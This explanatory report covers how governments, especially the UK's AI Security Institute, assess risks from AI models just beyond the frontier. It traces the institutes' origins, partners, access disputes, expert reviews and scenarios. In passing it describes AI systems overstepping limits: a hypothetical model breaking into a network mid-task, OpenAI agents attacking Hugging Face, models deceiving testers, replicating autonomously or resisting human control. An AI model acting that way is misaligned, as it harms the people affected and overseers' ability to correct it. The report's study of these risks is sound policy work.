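# How governments assess AI risks just beyond the current frontier

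## What these bodies are and why they look ahead

Since 2023 several governments have set up small research bodies to test the most capable AI models and advise ministers on the harm those models could do. Most of the testing is on models that a company has released or is about to release, but some of the work concerns models that nobody has built yet. The United Kingdom's body was the first and has published the most, and one of its earliest papers named this forward-looking work.

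The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published its first progress report on 7 September 2023, eight weeks before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit. It announced a partnership with ARC Evals (now METR), a non-profit that had tested pre-release models for OpenAI and Anthropic, "to assess risks just beyond the frontier" in the weeks before the summit. ARC Evals specialised in "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means a model's ability to copy itself to new machines, find the resources to keep running, and get past obstacles without a person's help.

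Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the frontier moves with every major release. The Taskforce did not define a risk just beyond the frontier, but it fairly clearly meant a harm that today's models cannot cause, or cannot cause reliably, and that the next few generations might. Its examples fit this reading. It wrote that AI systems could worsen cyber-attacks if they approached human ability at writing software, and biological threats if they grew better at modelling biology. ARC Evals' job was therefore to look for early signs of harms that depended on further progress.

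### From one researcher to a security institute

When Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, arrived in June 2023, he found one frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the Taskforce claimed a research team with more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) put the total at 168 years and called it the organisation's core performance measure, although it measures the experience of the people who joined rather than what they have found. He also reported that the organisation had 23 technical researchers. By October 2026, the organisation had become the AI Security Institute and had over 100 technical staff.

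On 2 November 2023, the last day of the summit, the government made the Taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's mission as ensuring that sudden leaps in AI would not catch the country, or humanity, unprepared. Its remit ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, which ministers called the most unlikely but extreme risk. The institute's first task was to prepare tests for powerful models that companies expected to release in 2024.

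The second change came on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the body would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit. It added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. It also promised closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security agencies.

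Kyle said that the Institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. Their account is about half right. Hogarth had listed four areas of testing a year earlier, and the three that dealt with misuse, autonomous systems and the strength of safety measures all survived. But the government had promised in 2023 to study bias, and had offered a tool to look for it in training data, so the remit did shrink on paper. The 2025 announcement also focused on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime without mentioning loss of control, but the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about that risk on 29 November 2026.

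The body has stayed inside the same department throughout, as a research directorate rather than a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the body has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

### Counterparts in other countries

Other governments followed quickly, and in November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the network too dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

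| Country | Body at founding | Founded | Present name |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Foundation Model Taskforce (renamed Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023), then AI Safety Institute | June 2023; Institute from 2 November 2023 | AI Security Institute |
| United States | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
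| European Union | European AI Office | Early 2024 | European AI Office |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | AI Safety Institute |
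| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 | INESIA |

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists Australia and Kenya as the other two members.

The American centre was called CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, until the autumn of 2026, and its older assessments carry that name. In late September President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes. The order did not change the legal definition of the technology. The centre was using its new title by 12 October.

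Unlike its British counterpart, the US centre has a remit that may limit forward-looking work. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, says in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that the centre's national security evaluations will concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Read strictly, that excludes any harm that nobody can demonstrate yet. The limit is less strict in practice, because the centre also helps test models before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

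### The basic terms

Evaluators distinguish between a model's *capability* and its *propensity*. Capability is the best performance testers can get from a model when they make it try, while propensity is how the model tends to behave unasked. A model that can break into a company's network when a tester tells it to has a capability. If it breaks into one during an unrelated task because that looked like the quickest way to finish, it has shown a propensity. A government needs to know about both, because a good score on one gives no assurance about the other.

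*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as web search. If three novices in ten complete a laboratory exercise with a search engine and five in ten complete it with a model, the uplift is two in ten, even if the model alone would have scored full marks in a written test. Hogarth set a similar question for AISI's work on misuse, which was how far AI systems lower the barriers for human attackers.

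*Safeguards* are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop misuse. Evaluators often switch them off for capability tests to learn what the model could do for an attacker who got around them, or who stole a model that may have no safeguards left. The results can overstate what an ordinary user could do with the public product. AISI tests the safeguards separately.

*Pre-deployment testing* is testing by an outside body before a model's public release. Leading companies agreed to it at the first summit. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. No test measures it directly. AISI's early plans instead listed abilities that would make it more likely, including the ability to replicate, deceive people and create more powerful AI models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 defines *recursive self-improvement*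 as AI creating more powerful AI models with no human involvement.

### Why assess a model that does not exist

These bodies look ahead mainly because governments take time to test models and act on the results. The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 with a team already in place, but Hogarth could not report that pre-deployment testing had begun until February 2024. A finding then has to go through officials and ministers, who may want their own advice. TechRadar reports that Trump has given his Super Intelligence Force, a White House group on the risks and opportunities of AI, 120 days to produce recommendations. Any legislation comes after that. Companies keep releasing models in the meantime, so by the time anyone acts on a finding about the best model, a better one may be out.

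The letter of 29 November 2026 shows how much this can matter. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI under the UK's presidency, but their leaders don't meet until November 2027, and the models will improve in the meantime. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI had found the length of cyber task AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months.

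Suppose for simplicity that on the day of the letter the best model could finish a cyber task that takes a skilled person one hour. At the older rate of one doubling every eight months, the leaders would face a model twelve months later that could finish a task of about 2 hours 50 minutes. At one doubling every five months, the task would grow to about 5 hours 17 minutes. In that case, a minister relying on the one-hour figure would be out by a factor of about five, and one relying on a forecast at the older rate would still expect little more than half the actual task length. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham himself conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit.

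Companies now use their strongest models internally for months before release, and some of those models may never go on sale. In a letter summarised by Inc. Russia, AISI warned that governments and independent researchers could therefore learn about real capabilities late. An assessment of "the next model" may then describe one that a company already uses internally. Testing before release does not fully solve this. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. The institute's technical primer adds that AI-assisted research could make progress outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test protections.

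When governments look ahead, they rely on predictions that nobody can check in time. Researchers can soon test a claim about a present model, but not one about a model due in eighteen months, and a government that acts on such a claim may burden a useful technology to prevent a harm that never comes. The computer scientist Yann LeCun welcomed the AI Safety Institute for a similar reason. In an endorsement that Hogarth printed, LeCun hoped that the Institute would bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations and methodologically dubious studies". The American restriction to demonstrable risks also addresses this problem, but it gives up the lead time that the British approach tries to gain. Which approach is better depends on how fast models improve and how bad the harm would be. Waiting for a demonstration does little damage if the harm is slow and reversible, but it could do far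 more if the harm is an engineered disease.

### From a measurement to a claim about harm

Every assessment of this kind has to combine a measurement of a current model with an assumption about how the next models will differ, and draw from them a conclusion about harm in the world. Disputes about AI risk are often unproductive because one side defends the measurement while the other attacks the assumption.

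The measurement usually has the strongest support. For cyber-attacks, it is the length of task that a model can complete alone, based on capability tests that a body repeats on each new model. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of such tests, begun in November 2023, and found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Evidence also comes from one-off experiments and from incidents in which a model did something its developers had not asked for. Such incidents are among the few direct observations of propensity. The usual doubt about these measurements is whether results from a test environment, perhaps with safeguards off, carry over to real conditions.

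Tests of present models cannot settle the assumption about the next ones. A trend over several generations helps, especially if it has held for a long time, but AISI's own figure fell from eight months to under five as newer models came in. Developers' data on unreleased models, and on how much of their research AI now does, can show whether the pace is likely to change. Experts can say what might break the trend. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's letter said that shortages of computing power and new training data could slow it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop in July 2025 on how far AI could automate AI research. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), sets out where the participants disagreed, which assumptions lay behind their views, and what new evidence could help decide between them. Expert discussion can probably do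 no more than that at this step.

Predicting the harm from a more capable model requires facts about people, including who will have access, whether the safeguards will hold against them, and whether defenders will gain as much from the model as attackers. Uplift studies give part of the answer, and specialists in crime or weapons can judge whether the tested task was what held attackers back. Records of real attacks are the most direct evidence, but they arrive late and are hard to interpret. According to The Straits Times, Burnham said that the UK had seen more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Better models could explain the increase, but so could wider use of old models or victims recognising the use of AI more quickly.

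Because the steps depend on one another, doubt accumulates. A reader might be 90% confident in a measurement, 60% confident that the trend will hold if the measurement is right, and 50% confident that harm will follow if the measurement is right and the trend holds. That reader should be 27% confident in the whole argument (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5). The harm might still come about in some other way, so its overall probability could be higher. Better testing could raise confidence in the measurement to 99%, but that would only raise the total to about 30%.

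AISI's letter is a good example of how to word such a conclusion and how to rely less on the forecast. Its central judgement, as Burnham read it to a parliamentary committee, was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Institute believed this but remained "highly uncertain". Reaching that judgement requires all three steps. The Institute also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This describes what researchers have shown so far, so a minister can accept it without taking a view on when those systems will arrive.

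## How assessments are commissioned and who supplies them

In 2023, few of the people who could assess future AI models worked for governments. The Frontier AI Taskforce therefore signed up eleven outside organisations between 7 September and 30 October that year. Its two progress reports from those weeks list the partners and roughly describe their tasks, so the episode is a useful example of how a government commissions such work. The reports contain much less about what the government got in return.

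### From a summit date to a demonstration

The Frontier AI Taskforce recruited its partners to a deadline. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had announced the AI Safety Summit for 1 and 2 November, and the Taskforce wanted something to show on the opening day. It announced its first six partners eight weeks before the summit. Three companies joined in mid-October, including Advai (Carruthers, 2023, *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce*). The last two organisations joined two days before the summit.

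Work can begin before it is announced, and the Taskforce had already been working with Apollo Research, one of the late arrivals. Still, eight weeks is too short for most controlled trials with human volunteers. A timetable this short tends to produce an *interim assessment*, a finding that researchers release before the study or the evidence is complete. The Taskforce was open about this and promised only "initial results" for the summit.

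It also had to choose which risks to study, and for the summit it chose misuse, societal harm, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress. Hogarth did not explain the choice in his reports, but the makeup of his advisory board may help explain it. The board included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It also included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Security officials usually worry about attackers and alignment researchers about control, and the list covered both concerns under misuse and loss of human control.

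Outside organisations worked with the Taskforce on different terms. Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty had contracts. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment, keeping their places at their own organisation. Hogarth described the other arrangements only as partnership, collaboration or engagement. He invited more organisations to come forward but did not describe a competition for the work or give any prices. The money was subject to the ordinary rules of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, including Treasury controls and reporting in the annual accounts.

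Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to giving the Frontier AI Taskforce "deep model access", but two days before the summit the Taskforce was still working with the companies to secure it. Much of the summit research therefore probably used models available to any customer, which was a handicap for a programme about risks beyond the frontier because the researchers had to extrapolate from those models.

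Hogarth did not describe how anyone would check the results. According to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*, the three contracted companies' findings would go into roundtable discussions with civil society groups, government representatives, leading AI companies and research experts. This was the closest thing to a review. Participants may notice an implausible claim, but a roundtable is a poor substitute for a reviewer who has the data. The plan also gave the AI companies a voice on research about their own products.

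The Taskforce planned to present ten-minute demonstrations at the summit. A presenter can show in that time that a model did something, but will struggle to explain how often it failed or how much effort the testers needed to get the result. Hogarth hoped the demonstrations would raise awareness of the risk and of the need for coordinated action. That aim was as much advocacy as science, and it gave the team a reason to pick striking examples.

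The government presumably decided what to publish, since Hogarth reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and ministers answered to Parliament for the Taskforce. Publication has since become more regular. In December 2025 the institute released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The government said in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report would become a regular publication and was not meant to make policy recommendations. Ministers are therefore left to decide how to respond to the institute's measurements.

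### What the Taskforce asked of its eleven partners

In the table's last column, "None named" means that Hogarth named no document, dataset or result from that partner in either progress report.

| Partner | Kind of organisation | What the Taskforce wanted | Public product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | Non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomy | Assess risks just beyond the frontier before the summit | None named |
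| Redwood Research | Non-profit AI safety research group | Help with the same agenda | None named |
| RAND | Non-profit policy research institute | Help with the same agenda | Study of AI in planning biological attacks |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity company | Study risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet | None named |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Non-profit that designs ways to govern technology | Develop tests of models' social effects | Work on AI rules written with public input |
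| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit concerned with society-wide AI risks | Connect the Taskforce with the wider scientific community | None named |
| Advai | Company that grew out of Ministry of Defence contracts | Study AI's effect on specialist skills and the risks around current safeguards | None named |
| Gryphon Scientific | Biosecurity consultancy | Same questions as Advai | None named |
| Faculty | AI company | Same questions as Advai | None named |
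| Apollo Research | AI safety group that studies deception by models | Improve understanding of loss of human control | Experiment on deception, shown at the summit |
| OpenMined | Non-profit that builds open-source tools for controlled access to AI | Build shared infrastructure for safety research | None named |

ARC Evals had the most forward-looking job of the eleven, but Hogarth reported no finding from it. The organisation, now called METR, lists no risk assessments between its March 2023 assessment of GPT-4 and Claude and its August 2024 assessment of GPT-4o. It may have briefed officials privately or helped prepare the demonstrations, and a government has good reason not to publicise a test that shows how to make a model copy itself. The Taskforce's public account does not show whether its first attempt to assess risks just beyond the frontier found anything.

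Not all of the work that appeared was commissioned, and only Apollo's experiment can be traced fairly clearly from a government request to the summit. RAND published an interim version of its study in October 2023 and the full version in January 2024. Its lead author, Christopher Mouton, was one of the two RAND researchers Hogarth had named as partners, but Hogarth did not claim the study as the Taskforce's own. He did cite the Collective Intelligence Project's work among recent publications by his team and partners, but the Project had carried it out with Anthropic, whose models the Taskforce hoped to test.

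Some of the gaps are unsurprising because the requests were so different. The three contracts were for research on how AI systems could "improve human capabilities in specialised fields", according to North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). Researchers can measure this kind of uplift. The Center for AI Safety's job was to "interface with and enable the broader scientific community", which need not produce a document. A government that wants to show what it bought would do better to request the first kind of work.

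### Who supplies the work now

The AI Security Institute does much of its testing with its own staff, but governments also work with outside organisations such as METR. METR is a partner of the institute, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, and belongs to a consortium run by NIST, the American standards agency. It has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

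METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious reason to please a client. But developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free tokens, the small units of text by which companies bill for model use. Long tests of AI agents use so many tokens that this is a valuable financial benefit. Access matters even more. METR lists 22 risk assessments since March 2023, and developers cooperated in 19 of them. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can therefore work without a developer's help, but it has mostly done so when the model was already publicly available.

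The British institute, AISI, also makes grants, and in February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects through its Alignment Project. Grants suit slow research on how to make AI systems safer, but are less useful to a minister who needs to know what next spring's models will be able to do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most critical asset and it could easily overstretch them. Their worry seems reasonable for work that needs close supervision, though a grant can buy expertise that the institute would struggle to hire on civil service pay.

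Governments also supply some assessment tools themselves. AISI wrote Inspect, a free software framework for running tests on AI models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the United States. Shared software lets two countries compare results without first arguing about how each ran its tests. But if Inspect scored some kind of task wrongly, several governments could reach the same false result and take their agreement as confirmation.

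Other suppliers build test environments. Irregular, a security company, makes simulated networks in which testers can watch a model attempt a cyber-attack. It belongs to a group that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, has convened on how to give outside evaluators access to models without creating new security risks. RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* also lists members from METR, Faculty and Google DeepMind. Bringing evaluators and developers together makes sense, because an outside tester with deep access to a powerful model is an attractive target for thieves, and a developer can fairly ask how that tester will protect the model. But it also gives Google DeepMind, a developer, a role in shaping the terms of outside evaluations.

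### Access by agreement and access by law

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on companies seeing some benefit in sharing one, which they often do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, which lets developers fix them before attackers find them. A company with a good result can also cite it when customers or politicians ask about safety. These benefits give a company little reason to share a model when it expects a bad result or is in a hurry.

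The American centre also works by agreement. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The recent change to CAISSI was part of a wider renaming at NIST, whose long-standing guide to its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), also had a new title by 30 September.

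In May 2026, the centre, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

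The American centre relies heavily on other parts of government for expertise. A group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) brings in specialists from departments such as Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, as well as the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Someone with access to secret weapons research can judge whether a model's answer would actually help an attacker, which few non-profits can do, but hardly any outsiders can check that judgement.

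NIST does have many outside organisations to draw on. Its AI consortium began in 2024 with about 200 members and had about 280 when NIST renamed it in 2026, dropping the word "safety". According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the agency had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. As in London, the number of partners is evidently a poor guide to output.

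The European Union has gone further and given its AI Office the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Office can do this when a company's documents do not settle whether the company is following the rules, or to investigate a serious risk across the Union. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for those fines.

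Besides legal powers, the AI Office needs people who know how to run the tests, so it also uses outside technical assistance. The Act's duties fall mainly on companies that place a model on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use or offers only to American customers. European officials can insist on testing more current models than British officials can, but because of this limit they may know no more than the British about future ones.

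### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Voluntary access seemed to work well for Britain until the summer of 2026. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But that month the United States imposed temporary export restrictions on both models, which largely shut out foreign users.

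Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. The model had relaxed safeguards, which made it the sort of system a security institute would want to examine. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test it before release, although similar American organisations had received access. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also presented the lack of access as the company's decision.

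The government's first response did not explain why AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1. When Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in the Commons, Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safer. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports both statements.

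Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access to the model, but wrote that it could still test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". If the leading companies' models are close in capability, testing one company's best model is a fair guide to what the others can do. This argument works for capability but is much weaker for safeguards and propensity, which depend on choices each company makes for itself.

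Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said Washington wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models, and had followed this policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

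Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" gave no reason for the restriction, and Bloomberg reported that AISI received no explanation. The American request probably prompted the decision, but nobody has published proof. OpenAI did share Astra with AISI before release, so either American agencies had already reviewed that model or the policy was looser than the official suggested.

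The White House soon backed down. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could share models with AISI again, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced the change the next day. He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

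Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between Politico's report and the return of access. The gap was longer for AISI, since approved American partners had been able to use Mythos 5.1 for 40 days by the time of the Telegraph's report. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every five months, it grows by about a fifth in 40 days. That delay is more tolerable for someone studying a long trend than for someone trying to warn a hospital or a bank before attackers get a similar model.

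Speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for AISI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would help against a company that found testing inconvenient. It would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which was not on general sale in Britain and whose developer was under pressure from its own government. The EU's AI Office would probably have faced the same difficulty. The dispute showed that British access depends on the US government as well as on the companies, and only an agreement between the two governments can do much about that.

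### How independent the suppliers are

Hogarth wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Outside institutes seem to fit that description, since they don't sell the models. In 2023 they also had skills that his department almost entirely lacked. Evaluators that work with a company are not always lenient with it. In August 2026, METR published an investigation into how OpenAI's own agents had attacked the AI firm Hugging Face, and it did so with OpenAI's cooperation.

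It is harder, though, for assessors to be independent of the field than of a single company. Hogarth's new staff included researchers from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and he named both organisations as partners in the same report. Christiano sat on Hogarth's advisory board and had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent body of ARC Evals. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, had earlier led the safety evaluation of an OpenAI model while working there. AISI still presents its senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a strength, and they surely are, since people who have trained large models know where to look for problems.

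The suppliers also shared a funder. By the time of the summit, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that treats catastrophic AI risk as a priority, had funded Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and RAND. If one donor chooses which groups can afford to grow, most of the experts available to the government will share that donor's view of which risks deserve study, even without pressure from the donor.

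People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. In 2026 he took a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and later resigned from ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers what assessment of conflicts of interest they had made before agreeing to let him hold both roles. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies. Their questions concerned ARIA, but an AISI official who hopes to work for an AI company has the same reason to avoid offending it.

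These ties can bias an assessment in opposite directions. Researchers who entered the field because they fear AI may read too much into a worrying result, while those who need access to a company's next model may soften their findings about its last one. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, and a reader usually can't tell which is larger.

Barring everyone with such ties would leave a government with very few competent testers. It would be more practical to publish the ties along with the findings, including who paid, who provided the model and whether the developer could change the text before publication. Someone outside the executive also needs to be able to question the testers, and Britain's record on this is mixed. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked to meet AISI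 in July and had waited almost two months for a response. AISI then offered a date in the party conference recess, when the committee's members would be away.

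## Expert reviews and scenarios

Governments can ask experts who study current AI models to review the risks of future models they cannot yet test. These reviews cost little and do not require any company's permission. In *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, published in October 2023 shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government introduced a discussion paper on frontier AI, a report looking ahead to 2030, and a security assessment that drew partly on intelligence.

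### How a government makes a review

Officials set a question and a date, researchers search the published work, and a small team writes a draft. Outside experts comment on the draft, and the team decides which comments to accept. The team also needs a rule for recording disagreement, because AI experts disagree about almost everything beyond the next model. It can report the majority view, average the estimates or print the whole range.

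The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), the office of the government's chief scientific adviser, prepared *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* from April to September 2023. The paper looks ahead to 2030 and draws on desk research and advice from over 50 experts, who worked to what GO-Science called "unreasonable deadlines". It mostly gives the range of expert views, which shows disagreement that an average would hide. The experts' dates for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most mental work, ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. GO-Science added that many people who called AGI imminent had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not inspect the models.

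The security assessment, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, instead assigned probabilities to its terms. "Unlikely" meant 25–35%, "highly unlikely" meant 10–20%, and "almost certain" meant at least 95%. Anyone can therefore check the forecasts against what happened, but outsiders can't read the intelligence behind them, so they can't trace why the analysts were as confident as they were.

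### The discussion paper of October 2023

Eight experts reviewed the UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI*. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano both sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. The other reviewers were Sara Hooker, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta, John McDermid and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The government stated that the paper represented neither its policy nor the views of the panel, which "only provided comments for consideration". This made it easier to publish worrying material before a summit, since neither ministers nor reviewers had to endorse it. However, readers can't tell which comments the drafters rejected.

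The paper's main claim about future models was that rapid progress would probably continue for several years. This claim was based on *scaling laws*, the finding that a language model gets predictably better at guessing the next word as developers add computing power and data. Models that do this better also tend to be better at many useful tasks, such as programming and mathematics. Developers had the money to keep scaling, so the drafters expected the improvement to last until about 2030, when further progress would probably need new methods.

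The argument supports forecasts of average performance, but not of any particular skill. The paper acknowledges that nobody could reliably predict which new capabilities a larger model would gain. This is a serious gap because the paper is about specific harms. A minister worried about engineered diseases needs to know when models will be able to help make one, which a forecast of average scores doesn't show.

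The drafters set out two conditions for loss of control. An AI system would need a disposition to reduce human control, either because someone had instructed it to or because it had picked up an unintended goal, and the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. They judged that the systems of 2023 showed only early signs of the relevant abilities, not enough to pose a significant risk, and noted that many experts thought the danger very unlikely.

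The paper's main weakness was that it set out to support a view the government already held, stated in the introduction, that more research into AI risk was needed. It then focused on evidence for risks and concluded that more research was necessary. The evidence may be good, but it is best read as the case for one side.

### Five scenarios for 2030

GO-Science also wrote five scenarios, which are stories about possible futures that officials can use to test policies. It started with five important uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate.

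The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how its team turned this list into scenarios. The team gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, open-source developers unexpectedly release highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s, and these cause accidents and help attackers. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, capable but narrow systems put many people out of work. In *AI "Wild West"*, moderately capable systems from many countries contribute to a wave of fraud and other crime. In *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge*, a large company launches a system it calls AGI, which testers can't fully evaluate. In *AI Disappoints*,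 progress is slow and investors move on to other technologies.

The experts voted for variety, so the five scenarios don't indicate likelihood, and it would be a mistake to give each a one-in-five chance. GO-Science also left out new government interventions and any future that was largely benign. Both choices make sense for testing policies, since a benign future would test them very little. But a minister who reads the scenarios as a forecast will see five futures with significant problems and no new government action to address them.

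### The International AI Safety Report

At the first summit, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks, and the UK commissioned Bengio to lead a report. His team finished an interim version in May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* lists the interim version's main findings and says its rule was to highlight areas of consensus, uncertainty and dissent. The full report followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that no industry or government influenced its content.

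Bengio's team then published two shorter updates in late 2025. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November (Australian government, *Second key update*, 2025). In February 2026, in time for the summit in India, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

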